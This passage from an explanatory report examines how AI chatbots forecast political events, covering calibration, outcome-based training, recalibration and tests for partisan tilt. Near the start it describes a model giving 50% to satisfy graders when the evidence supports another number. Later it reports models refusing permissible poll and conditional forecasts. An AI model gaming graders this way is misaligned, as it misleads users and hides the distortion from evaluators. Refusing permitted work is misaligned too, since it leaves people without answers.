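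This condition rules out a partisan lean but not hedging. A model that always gives 50% satisfies it, and so does one that turns every 85% into 70% and every 15% into 30%. Neutrality alone therefore doesn't determine which number a model should give. The requirement to report the evidence accurately has to come from honesty rules, which both companies have. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model should by default not mislead users through untrue statements or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. A model that gives 50% when it has good grounds for 85% breaks that rule.

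### The case for restraint

Developers can reasonably be wary of confident political forecasts, partly because the forecasts may influence elections. When a chatbot repeats a forecast to millions of people, some may skip voting because their candidate looks safe or doomed, and donors may move their money. The direction of these effects is hard to predict, because a high number could make a candidate's supporters complacent or draw in people who like to back a winner.

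Errors also do more harm when many people rely on the same model. If ten newspapers each miss by about ten points, and their mistakes are independent, the average of their forecasts will typically miss by only about three. When everybody consults the same model, they all get its full ten-point error. A developer whose model has no record on political questions has good reason to discount its most extreme forecasts until it has one. But the developer should do this by moving them toward the rate at which similar events happen, which is far from 50% for the removal of a president.

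Wrongly calling a race a toss-up also influences people. If supporters of a candidate with a 15% chance of winning read in a model's forecast that the race is even, some will give money or time they would have spent on a closer race. A developer who wants to avoid influencing an election therefore has more reason to withhold a forecast than to give a wrong one.

Disputed resolution terms, which are common in politics, are another good reason for caution. Officials, judges and journalists may disagree about whether a president has defied a court order, so a forecaster has to predict both what will happen and how people will classify it. Suppose an event is 90% likely, but if it happens, there is a 20% chance that whoever settles the question will decide it didn't count. The chance of a "yes" is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. This move toward the middle is legitimate, and its size comes from an estimate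 that the model can explain to the user.

A developer could also decide that its chatbot should openly decline to forecast elections, perhaps only in the last days before a vote. Users would get no forecast, but they would know that the chatbot had withheld one. OpenAI's rules make this difficult. The 2025 version says that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself a form of agenda, and the company's bias evaluation penalises political refusals that lack a valid reason. Anthropic also tracks refusals. The companies had good reason to discourage them, because they make a chatbot useless on subjects people care about. But a model under pressure both to answer and to avoid looking partisan can satisfy graders by giving a probability of 50% when the evidence supports a different number, which is less honest than a refusal and harder for graders to detect.

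The public may not push developers to fix this. When OpenAI surveyed people about its rules, they largely agreed with the principles on expressing uncertainty and on objectivity, and disagreed with the company mostly about topics such as political content. People can support both principles and still disagree about whether an 85% forecast is objective when some of them dislike what it predicts.

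## How can a model be trained or corrected to give calibrated forecasts?

Developers can train a model by rewarding its forecasts according to what later happened rather than what raters thought of them. They can also leave the model unchanged and use its past errors to adjust the probabilities it gives. Both methods have made forecasts more accurate in tests, and both can turn hedging into overconfidence. Nobody knows whether either would remove hedging that occurs only on political questions, because researchers have mostly reported results averaged over all topics.

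### A reward for the honest number

Developers can use the negative Brier score as a reward. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means a model maximizes its expected reward only by reporting its actual probability estimate. If that estimate is 85%, reporting either 50% or 99% lowers the expected reward. The reward can't supply information the model lacks, but it penalizes forecasts that leave out information the model has.

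Raters' preferences don't necessarily reward a model for reporting its actual estimate. If a rater gives the highest marks to 50% because it sounds fair, the model scores best by answering 50%, whether its actual estimate is 85% or 15%.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes is not enough to make a model calibrated, because the best forecast to give also depends on how the penalty is calculated. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1). If the model's estimate were 51%, the expected penalty would be about 0.50 for a forecast of 51% and 0.49 for a forecast of 100%, so training would favor a forecast of certainty. The corrected reward that Leng and colleagues proposed has a similar flaw.

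### Training on outcomes can overshoot

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier reward to train a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. They gave the model news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and asked for a probability. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because a second pass would have let it learn the answers. The 1,265 test questions all came after the last training question had resolved.

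One version ended up far too bold. It put 39.3% of its forecasts in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. It gave a probability of 0 that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron. Another answer ended "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Extreme forecasts are sometimes right, but a probability of exactly 1 rules out the error that "unless I'm missing something" allows for.

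Much of the problem came from a detail of the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several forecasts for the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Standard GRPO also divides the difference between each forecast's score and that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

That division discards the size of each win. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and the model writes one forecast of 70% and one of 80%. If the event happens, the 80% forecast scores better by 0.05. If it doesn't, the 80% forecast scores worse by 0.15. On average the 80% forecast scores worse by 0.01, so the score correctly favours the 70% forecast. After the division, every win or loss counts the same, and the 80% forecast wins 70% of the time, so training favours it. Training likewise favours 90% over 80%, and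 so on up to certainty.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) analysed this problem for yes-or-no outcomes. When Turtel and colleagues dropped the division, the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell to 7.9%, but some answers began to switch between English and Chinese or break down into fragments.

The researchers therefore added guardrails. An automatic scorer deducted reward for stray foreign-language passages, nonsense text and missing explanations, and could add reward for a good explanation. With these guardrails and a training set of about 100,000 questions, most of them machine-written, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the extreme tenths. The guardrails probably did little to curb overconfidence, because they penalise garbled text and the version with neither guardrails nor division had already made even fewer extreme forecasts.

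The table gives the final results. ReMax is another training method that avoids the division.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

After outcome training, a small model performed as well as or slightly better than o1, a leading model at the time, but much worse than the market.

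Later work has repeated both the gains and the risk. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for news as well as forecast, with and without the division. In these runs, the division made the probabilities worse and the forecasts too extreme, but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely occurred. With more than two possible outcomes, the division can mathematically flatten forecasts too. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that Eternis-Forecaster 8B, another forecaster trained by reinforcement learning, was overconfident. Simple readouts of its internal activity gave better-calibrated estimates than its stated confidence. A developer could report such a readout instead of the model's stated probability, but outsiders can't do this for a closed model.

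Ye and colleagues also separated the effect of outcome training on finding evidence from its effect on turning evidence into probabilities. When the trained and untrained models read identical articles, the trained model's Brier score, summed over all possible answers, was better by about 0.06. Switching to the articles that the trained model had found improved each model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, which is the step where hedging would occur, although reducing overconfidence could produce the same gain.

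### The choice of scoring rule

Many formulas reward honesty as the Brier score does. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five of them as rewards for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained it on 7,076 questions about news events, including politics, economics and sports, and tested it on 965 others. Their training left out the division by the standard deviation.

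They also left out the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting version during preference training. If the starting version hedges, the penalty preserves some of that hedging.

Training with the Brier reward improved the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. Always forecasting the overall frequency of events, 28.5%, would have scored 0.204. Calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier reward and to 0.043 with a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident misses much more heavily. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that then happens loses 4.6 points under the logarithmic rule and at most one under the Brier rule.

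The least successful rule, Beta(8,8), left the calibration error at 0.095. It too rewards honesty in theory, but it concentrates its penalties on errors near 50%. A model gains almost nothing by changing a forecast from 10% to 2%, so training barely teaches it to make that change. A developer who wants accurate forecasts of unlikely events, such as the removal of a president, needs a rule with larger penalties for errors near 0%.

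The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did. Training may have corrected a tendency to hedge on unlikely events, or it may have corrected a bias toward answering "yes". The main results also don't separate politics from other topics.

### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence together

Developers train most reasoning models on questions with checkable answers and reward only correctness, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q* along with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

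reward = *o* − (*q* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A penalty alone would not be enough, since the model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state zero confidence and lose nothing. The logarithmic rule fails for a related reason. An answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. This problem doesn't arise when a developer fixes the event and the model only supplies a probability, so the logarithmic reward could work well for forecasting.

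Damani and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Rewarding only correctness left a calibration error of 0.37. The combined reward cut this to 0.03 and hardly changed accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% when only correctness was rewarded). Telling the model trained only on correctness to analyse its own uncertainty helped much less, reducing its error only to 0.34.

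On six other sets of questions, the combined reward left an error of 0.21, much better than the 0.46 from rewarding correctness alone but still large. The model also sometimes had high confidence in several answers that couldn't all be right. These questions had known answers, but the same reward would suit "Who will win the election?", where naming a party with 85% confidence is a forecast.

### Recalibration

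A developer who can't retrain a model can still correct its numbers. Platt scaling, also called logistic recalibration, uses the formula

log-odds of corrected forecast = *a* × log-odds of original forecast + *b*.

A factor *a* above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and the shift *b* raises or lowers all of them. The developer chooses the values of *a* and *b* that make the outcomes of past forecasts most probable.

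For the forecaster who says 70% and 30% when the right figures are 90% and 10%, *a* equals the calibration slope of about 2.6 and *b* is zero. The correction turns 70% into 90% and leaves 50% unchanged. It would also turn 60% into 74% and 80% into 97%, but this forecaster has never used those numbers, so there is no evidence that the formula suits them.

If the 30% forecasts had been accurate instead, the fit would give *a* of about 1.8 and *b* of about 0.67. It would raise a 50% forecast to 66%, because this forecaster's errors are all in the same direction.

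The correction factor depends on which questions the developer fits it to. *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.1071 when the researchers fitted the correction to other questions from the same benchmark, compared with 0.1104 when they fitted it to Halawi and colleagues' older collection. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can adjust forecasts in any way that preserves their order, scored 0.1134 when fitted to the older collection, hardly better than no correction. Recalibration also pushes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% further from the truth.

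Correcting each forecast separately can make related forecasts contradict each other. Suppose a model gives three candidates 60%, 25% and 15%. Multiplying the log-odds by √3, the factor the AIA system uses, changes these to about 67%, 13% and 5%, which add up to 85%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, the same multiplier increased such contradictions by 28% and slightly worsened accuracy.

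The researchers got better results there by training a small model to read a group of related forecasts, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise them jointly. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced the various kinds of contradiction by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The small model could apparently use the reasoning to identify which forecast was wrong, which no formula applied to the numbers alone can do.

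### Averaging, and why averages may need stretching

Averaging several forecasts of the same event improves the Brier score for a purely arithmetical reason:

average of the separate scores = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts.

If one run of a model gives 60% and another gives 80%, the Brier score of their 70% average is 0.01 better than the average of their two scores, whichever way the question resolves. In the AIA tests, averaging ten runs improved the score by 0.0042, which implies that the runs typically differed from their average by six or seven percentage points. Asking a model to pick the best of the ten forecasts gave almost no improvement over using a single one.

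Averaging removes random variation between runs, but it leaves any hedging they share. It can also create underconfidence when forecasters have separate evidence, as in the bin Laden example, and the less their evidence overlaps, the larger the correction should be. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters who share no evidence each arrive at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Someone with both sets of evidence should multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. The average is still 75%, and multiplying its log-odds by 2 gives the correct 90%. If both forecasters had read the same articles, 75% would already be correct, and the factor would be 1. Copies of one model that search the same news fall somewhere between these cases, so a factor such as √3 may help one system and harm another.

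Stretching forecasts away from 50% also assumes that 50% was the sensible starting point. Suppose events of some kind happen 10% of the time, and separate evidence leads two forecasters to each raise the chance to 25%. Each forecaster's evidence triples the odds, so together they justify odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. Doubling the log-odds of their average forecast gives 10%, the same as if neither had found any evidence. Platt scaling can avoid this mistake through the shift *b* if the developer fits it to events with a similar starting rate. Many political questions concern rare events, so a fixed stretch away from 50% is risky for them.

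### Capping

Capping a tournament bot's forecasts, for example at 95% and 5%, limits how many points it loses for a confident mistake. Under the logarithmic rule Metaculus uses to score bots, forecasting 95% instead of 99% lowers a bot's score by 0.04 points when it is right and raises the score by 1.61 points when it is wrong. The cap therefore improves the bot's average score if more than about 2.5% of its 99% forecasts turn out wrong, which is plausible for a bot that sometimes misreads questions.

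A cap on extreme forecasts is a mild hedge. It leaves an overly cautious forecast of 70% unchanged and overstates any outcome less likely than its floor. A 5% floor overstates a 0.5% chance tenfold, and in a primary with eleven hopeless candidates it gives them a combined 55%. Capping makes sense as a safeguard against blunders that the bot's maker can't otherwise catch, and a maker who fixes the blunders can loosen the cap. Recalibration, which improved the scores of Metaculus bots, can be combined with a cap as long as the cap is applied last.

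### Preferences in training or afterwards

A developer may have good reasons unrelated to accuracy for being cautious. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks whether such preferences should be applied during training or in a later step.

Suppose a newspaper is deciding whether to prepare staff for a disputed election result, and failing to prepare for a dispute would cost four times as much as preparing needlessly. It should prepare whenever the chance of a dispute is above 20%. A developer could build this cost difference into training by weighting missed disputes four times as heavily as false alarms, which would train the model to forecast 50% when its actual estimate is 20%. The newspaper could then prepare whenever the forecast is above 50%. Alternatively, the developer could train the model to report its 20% estimate, and the newspaper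 could apply its own threshold.

Both routes would lead to the same decisions if the model's knowledge were fixed, but training also determines which distinctions a model learns to make. Gans shows that, under certain conditions, building preferences into training pulls the model's beliefs toward the overall frequency and merges cases it could otherwise have told apart, which no later adjustment can separate. An honest forecast also serves people with other purposes, such as an insurer who needs the 20% figure. Gans describes preference training as a possible "capability tax" on models that many people use for different purposes.

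This argument is mathematical, and one of its conditions fails for some common ways of weighting errors. Gans also identifies an exception, which is that building preferences into training can be better when users struggle to apply the right threshold themselves. For example, someone who reads 20% as "it won't happen" might make a better decision after seeing an inflated number.

The exception looks weak for political forecasts because their users want such different things. A probability inflated to suit a campaign's lawyers would mislead a journalist. A developer concerned only with how a forecast will look can train the model to give its best estimate and decide separately when to show it.

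### Few political outcomes, and late ones

All these methods need resolved events, and each one provides little information. If a party with an 85% chance of winning loses, as will happen in 15% of such races, the Brier rule scores a hedged forecast of 70% better than the accurate 85%. It takes about 90 independent races before the accurate forecaster's average lead is twice its standard error. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists noisy and sparse outcomes among the main obstacles to such training. Old questions are hard to use instead, because a model may remember how they turned out.

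*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on real outcomes as they arrive and saves a new version after each day of training. Ye and colleagues scored forecasts made on several dates for the same event, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 exercises. This helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. But four forecasts of one Senate race share one result, so the method can't create the independent political outcomes that a test of hedging needs.

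A model can be trained to match market prices, which are available immediately and are less noisy than a single outcome. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to match market probabilities more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Matching the market is a doubtful goal for politics, however, because Le found that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket were too close to 50%. Training a model to copy them would teach it to hedge.

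A correction fitted to all topics together can miss a problem that affects only one. Suppose a tenth of the questions are political and need their log-odds doubled, while the rest need no change. A single multiplier fitted to the whole set would be roughly 1.1. It would move a political forecast of 70% to about 72%, when the right figure is 84%, and make the other forecasts slightly too extreme.

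*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a partial solution for a benchmark that draws questions from nine sources. It uses the same factor *a* for every source but adds a separate shift for each, and it keeps those shifts small unless the data clearly support them. A developer could treat politics as a source. That would correct a general tendency to overstate the chance of political events, but it wouldn't correct hedging, because a shift moves 70% and 30% in the same direction and correcting hedging requires moving them further apart. Politics would need its own factor *a*, which takes far more resolved questions to estimate reliably.

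Even a successful correction might not improve forecasts in ordinary chat. In these experiments the model receives a precise question and a request for a number, often with news articles. A chatbot user may ask only whether the Democrats will win, halfway through a conversation about something else. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that nobody had tested whether the skill of one model, trained on tens of thousands of news-based questions, carried over to expert tournaments. Recalibration is also harder in chat, because software has to find a probability in the chatbot's prose before it can adjust it.

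The order of training may matter too. If a developer trains a model on outcomes and then on raters' preferences, the second stage could bring back the hedging that the first removed. The developer could check for this by comparing calibration slopes after each stage, on both casual and formal questions.

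## How can a calibrated forecast avoid being seen as partisan?

A model can be free of partisan lean and still look partisan to people who dislike its forecasts. Developers can test for a real lean by checking whether the model's errors tend to favour one party. Changing how readers see a forecast is harder. In experiments, people trusted forecasts more when the forecasts favoured their own candidate or turned out right, and a developer can't honestly ensure either.

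### Testing whether errors favour a party

The test needs resolved questions, each labelled by the party whose supporters would welcome a "yes". The error on a question is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The model's tilt is then

tilt = ½ × (average error on events Democrats want − average error on events Republicans want).

A positive tilt means that the model overrates the chances of what Democrats want, relative to what Republicans want.

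Suppose a model forecasts 100 events that Democrats want and 100 that Republicans want, and 40 of each happen. Its forecasts average 46% for the first group and 34% for the second. The average errors are +0.06 and −0.06, so the tilt is 0.06, which could still be luck. If the model gave every question on one side the same forecast, the standard error would be √(0.24/200), or about 0.035, and the tilt would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero. Detecting a tilt of this size four times out of five would take about 520 independent questions.

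The table compares three forecasters on such a set. On each side, half of the events have a true chance of 70% and the other half 10%.

| Forecaster | Events Democrats want | Events Republicans want | Tilt | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and impartial | 70% or 10% | 70% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.150 |
| Informed but leaning | 76% or 16% | 64% or 4% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.154 |
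| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

The lean hardly affects the Brier score, so a leaderboard based on that score would not reveal it. A constant 50% forecast has no tilt but is useless, so anyone who reports a tilt should also report resolution. Informative forecasts also make a lean easier to detect. The leaning forecaster in the table has a standard error of about 0.027, so the same tilt is 2.2 standard errors from zero.

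Even a model that always answers 50% has zero tilt only when both sides' events happen equally often. If 60% of the events Democrats want happen and 40% of the events Republicans want happen, its tilt is −0.10, toward the Republicans. A hedging model will therefore look biased against whichever party gets more of the outcomes it wants. A calibrated model can also look biased if all the questions come from one election in which the polls missed in the same direction, so the test should cover several elections.

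A political quiz is no substitute for this test. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, and their answers agreed most with left-wing politicians. But the questionnaire results did not predict how nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Two of the nine voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates.

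Underestimating the probability of change could also distort a badly designed tilt test. Suppose a model's forecasts are six percentage points too low for every change, and three-quarters of the questions are about changes that Democrats want, with the rest about changes that Republicans want. A simple average over all the questions would show a tilt of −0.03. The formula above gives zero because it averages each party's questions separately before combining them.

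Human experts can fail this kind of test. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) matched economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey to their political affiliations. Under Republican presidents, Republican-affiliated forecasters predicted 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more economic growth than Democratic-affiliated ones, and they were less accurate than under Democratic presidents. Forecasts of inflation, unemployment and interest rates showed no such gap. Kay and colleagues' explanation is that growth data are noisier, which leaves more room for prior beliefs. If AI models behave similarly, developers should look for a partisan tilt on topics where evidence is thin, since an average over all topics could hide it.

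The closest thing to such a test on AI models uses poll results instead of events. The nine models in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* overrated Kamala Harris's favourability, but their errors about Donald Trump were smaller and varied in direction depending on the poll. If the models had been too generous to every politician, they would have overrated both candidates. Refusals complicate this comparison. Claude 3 Haiku gave figures for Trump but declined to give any for Harris, so a test that dropped unanswered questions would have judged it only on Trump.

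### Swapping the parties

Developers can use mirrored questions before a model has a forecasting record, because the test doesn't depend on outcomes. They describe the polls, fundraising and candidates' experience in an invented race, then swap the party names and every detail that depends on them. If the model judges both parties by the same method, its two forecasts should mirror each other. The candidates should be fictional, because what the model has read about a real person would affect its forecast.

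*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses a similar design to test how models vote on real motions from several parliaments. The researchers attributed the same motion to each party in turn, including all 15 in the Dutch parliament. When a party's name made a model more supportive, the effect was generally small to moderate, but it varied widely between models and countries.

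A candidate's party can be legitimate evidence in a forecast. Suppose a model gives a Republican with a six-point lead an 85% chance of winning and a Democrat with the same lead 79%. Both forecasts are correct if polls typically understate Republicans' margins by three-quarters of a point and the remaining polling error has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, even though the gap looks partisan. Polls did understate Trump's support in both 2016 and 2020. A developer who sees unequal answers should therefore ask what difference in the evidence would justify them, and check it against past elections. Equal answers are right only when the evidence is equal, which it isn't in a Wyoming Senate race, for example, where Republicans are heavily favored.

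Mirrored questions can't detect hedging. They also supply all the evidence, so they can't detect bias in what a model searches for in the news. The signed-error test can detect this search bias, because a one-sided search leads to one-sided errors on real events.

### Using forecast errors to define neutrality

*Political alignment of LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes forecast errors as a way to decide what counts as an objective viewpoint. Its writer had won a contest to improve the combined predictions of 500 people on 300 geopolitical questions. The contest was run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. One of the writer's most effective techniques was to correct for forecasters' political biases, using the model

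error = *C* · *B*,

where *C* is the question's political charge and *B* is the forecaster's bias. Each can be a list of numbers, one for each dimension of political disagreement, in which case the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With a single left–right dimension, the leaning forecaster in the table has a bias of 0.06, and the questions have charges of +1 or −1. A question about rain in Paris has a charge near zero.

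This method doesn't require anyone to label the questions. Given many forecasters' errors on the same questions, matrix factorisation, a standard technique, finds the charges and biases that best reproduce those errors. An analyst can then subtract each forecaster's estimated bias from later forecasts, including forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Subtracting in log-odds would be safer, because taking six percentage points off a 4% forecast leaves a negative probability.

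Measuring political bias against outcomes has the advantage that neutrality does not have to fall halfway between the parties. If one party's supporters have been more accurate about a subject, an unbiased model will agree with them about it. But outcomes are a less reliable guide to neutrality than this suggests. When an unlikely event happens, almost everybody's forecast was too low, so the strongest pattern in the errors may be shared surprise. The left-right divide appears mainly in how forecasters differ from one another, so "zero bias" can come to mean the bias of the average forecaster. To measure bias relative to the truth, there must be enough resolved questions for the surprises to cancel out.

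A commenter on the post argued that politics would influence both the choice of questions and the source of the answers. For example, inflation figures under the Trump administration come from that administration, which the commenter said had already fired statisticians over unwelcome employment numbers. Someone who expects high inflation may also expect manipulated figures, so their forecast of the official number could look unbiased. The writer replied that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that if they did, the question would have a low charge and the method would need more questions. This addresses the statistical problem, but a model trained on falsified figures would still learn to predict them. Including questions that resolve by independent price data would help detect this.

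On the choice of questions, the commenter imagined an activist who opposes a policy for one reason while the public opposes it for a different, mistaken reason. The activist benefits if models repeat the mistake, and so has a motive to block any question that would expose it. The writer answered that biases tend to go together, as views on the war in Ukraine do with views on American domestic issues. A bias about Ukraine would therefore still show in answers to other questions, even if every question about Ukraine were removed. The commenter replied that factions would then fight over whole groups of questions.

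The writer's answer works for a broad party lean but not an error confined to one topic. Choosing questions by a rule fixed in advance, such as using every political question with enough forecasters on a given site, would give the factions less to argue about, though they could still dispute the choice of site.

The writer accepted that people can expect the same consequences from a policy and still disagree about whether those consequences are good. The writer said that a debiased model could describe how income inequality affects growth and crime, but could not determine by reasoning whether inequality is bad in itself. The method can therefore correct a model's forecasts and still leave its prose slanted.

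### How people read election probabilities

Readers often misunderstand an election forecast before they judge whether it is fair. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Each participant saw the expected vote share of a candidate who shared their views, the candidate's chance of winning, or both. A 55% vote share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

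| What participants saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% forecast expected a landslide, but they put the chance of winning at only about 70%. If readers shrink every forecast's log-odds in the same proportion, a model that has already hedged from 87% to 70% will leave them thinking the chance is about 59%. Westwood and colleagues note that some of this discounting may be sensible, because forecasters often underestimate polling error. But some of it was confusion, since 8.6% of the people who saw only the chance of winning gave almost the same number for the expected vote share.

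Vote shares mislead people in the other direction. In an experiment by Urminsky and Shen, described in Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them*, people who were told that Hillary Clinton would probably get 53% of the vote in 2016 guessed, on average, that she had a 62% chance of winning. The forecast behind that figure gave her 85%. *High Chances and Close Margins* reports the same kind of discrepancy across five studies. A chatbot that avoids probabilities and says only that a candidate is "ahead by a few points" will therefore make many races sound closer than they are.

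Partisanship adds to the misreading. In a follow-up study of 178 people by Westwood and colleagues, participants reported a chance of victory about 15 points lower when the forecast was about the candidate they disagreed with.

Forecasts may also affect turnout, which gives campaigns another reason to resent them. Westwood and colleagues ran a game in which 1,171 people could pay $1 to vote for their team, then gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it lost. Raising one team's chance from 50% to 70% lowered voting by 3.4%, and raising it to 90% lowered it by 6.9%. But in another voting game, Yang, Mortenson and colleagues (*In Dice We Trust*, 2024) found that, with one type of display, turnout among a candidate's supporters rose from 16% at a 15% chance of winning to 89% at an 85% chance. They caution against generalising from their turnout results. A campaign could cite the first game to complain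 that a favourable forecast makes its voters complacent, or the second to complain that an unfavourable one makes them give up.

### What to put beside the number

*In Dice We Trust* was mainly about trust in election forecasts. Its 498 participants went through ten simulated presidential elections and chose which forecasting website to consult each time. By the end of the largest experiment, they chose a short text summary 44% of the time, a dot chart 37%, and a chart of ranges 18%. This is encouraging for chatbots, which mostly answer in text. Trust also rose when a forecast was right or favoured the participant's candidate.

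A study during the 2022 midterms suggests putting the explanation of a forecast's methods near the top of the page. In *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues showed 1,327 people forecasts for governors' races. Before the election, the most common reason people gave for trusting a forecast was that it matched what they already believed. In about 10% of responses, participants attributed immoral motives to the forecasters, such as a political agenda, although the researchers had tried to be accurate and neutral. The website explained its methods further down the page, but mouse-tracking data suggested that more than 60% of participants may never have scrolled that far.

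A chatbot should therefore state the number first, then immediately give the base rate and the main evidence. Asked about Trump's removal, it might answer: "About 13%. The Senate has never removed a president. Conviction takes 67 votes, and Democrats will hold only 56 seats from January, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join them." In the Senate experiment by Westwood and colleagues, putting the chance of winning before the vote share made people's estimates slightly more extreme, and so slightly closer to the stated chance. Adding the vote share reduced the proportion of people who confused the two figures from 8.6% to 2.1%, but also made people discount the chance more. Stating a margin of error had no effect.

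Giving both sides' chances, such as 85% for one candidate and 15% for the other, may also help. In the midterm study, a display with a separate chart for each candidate seemed to reduce the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust. People also found this display the most confusing, so the smaller gap may not reflect better understanding.

Showing a market or crowd forecast beside the model's own lets readers see whether the model is an outlier. Combining the two can also improve accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system did worse than the market consensus on heavily traded questions, but that combining the two beat the consensus alone. The model should make its forecast before it sees the market price, or showing both numbers adds little. It should also mention Le's finding that prices in political markets have tended to be too close to 50%.

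Comparing forecasts can reveal that forecasters interpret a question differently. Bright Line Watch asked whether the administration would alter or delay a major economic statistic in 2025–2026. The Metaculus crowd gave 25%, while the three AI systems gave 14%, 38% and 85%. Many of the large gaps for that period came from disputes over whether a past event met the question's terms. The correlation between the crowd and the median AI forecast was 0.30 for 2025–2026 and 0.88 for 2027–2028, a period for which no such dispute was yet possible. A chatbot that finds widely differing forecasts should check the question's terms before telling the user that experts disagree about the future.

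The chatbot can also say what would change its estimate. If it puts removal at 13% and impeachment by the House at 65%, then its estimate of removal should rise to 20% once the House impeaches, because 65% of 20% is 13%. A sceptical reader can check that arithmetic and later check whether the model does give 20%. If the chatbot names news that would raise its forecast and news that would lower it, each side can also see that its evidence would count. None of these experiments tested whether such statements make partisans less suspicious.

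Finally, a developer can publish a record of every forecast, dated before the outcome, along with the model's refusals, tilt and resolution. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, warn that incentives can shape how much uncertainty forecasters report, because calibration in presidential elections is so hard to check. A complete record makes such distortion harder to hide, but it may not persuade the public. *In Dice We Trust* found that showing people how each result compared with the range of predicted outcomes had little or no effect on trust. In the midterm study, the one forecast that picked the wrong winner, in Nevada, lowered people's belief in the forecasters' competence by an estimated 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. A record across hundreds of questions might do more to convince journalists and researchers, who can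 check it for everyone else.

### Forecasts as a middle ground between opinion and fact

In July 2026 Scott Alexander argued in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that forecasting could become the "opinion layer" of AI. Companies discourage chatbots from holding opinions on controversial questions, often the ones where good judgement would be most useful. Alexander places forecasts in a "fertile middle ground between opinion and fact", because people can choose a method for its record of correct predictions instead of its politics. If a user asked how to vote in 2028, a chatbot would describe what the country might look like under JD Vance and under Gavin Newsom, and let the user decide which they preferred instead of naming a candidate itself.

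This keeps the final value judgement with the user, but someone still has to choose which consequences to describe. A forecast that covers unemployment and leaves out abortion, or the reverse, can favour one candidate even if every number is accurate. The chatbot could ask users which outcomes matter to them and then give the same list for both candidates. The outcomes should also be ones that people of different politics would measure the same way. Bright Line Watch asked political scientists how they expected to rate American democracy in 2032, on a 100-point scale, under different winners. The average was 72 under a Democrat, 67 under a Republican whom Trump had not endorsed and 49 under one whom he had. Many Republicans would dispute the rating itself, so a chatbot that presented those figures as neutral consequences would be asking them to accept their opponents' measure of democracy.

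Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. Only one candidate wins, so forecasts of what would happen under the other never resolve. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* asked several models for economic forecasts under different election results, but Claude and Gemini refused to answer. The paper reports no known study that had tested such forecasts against past elections.

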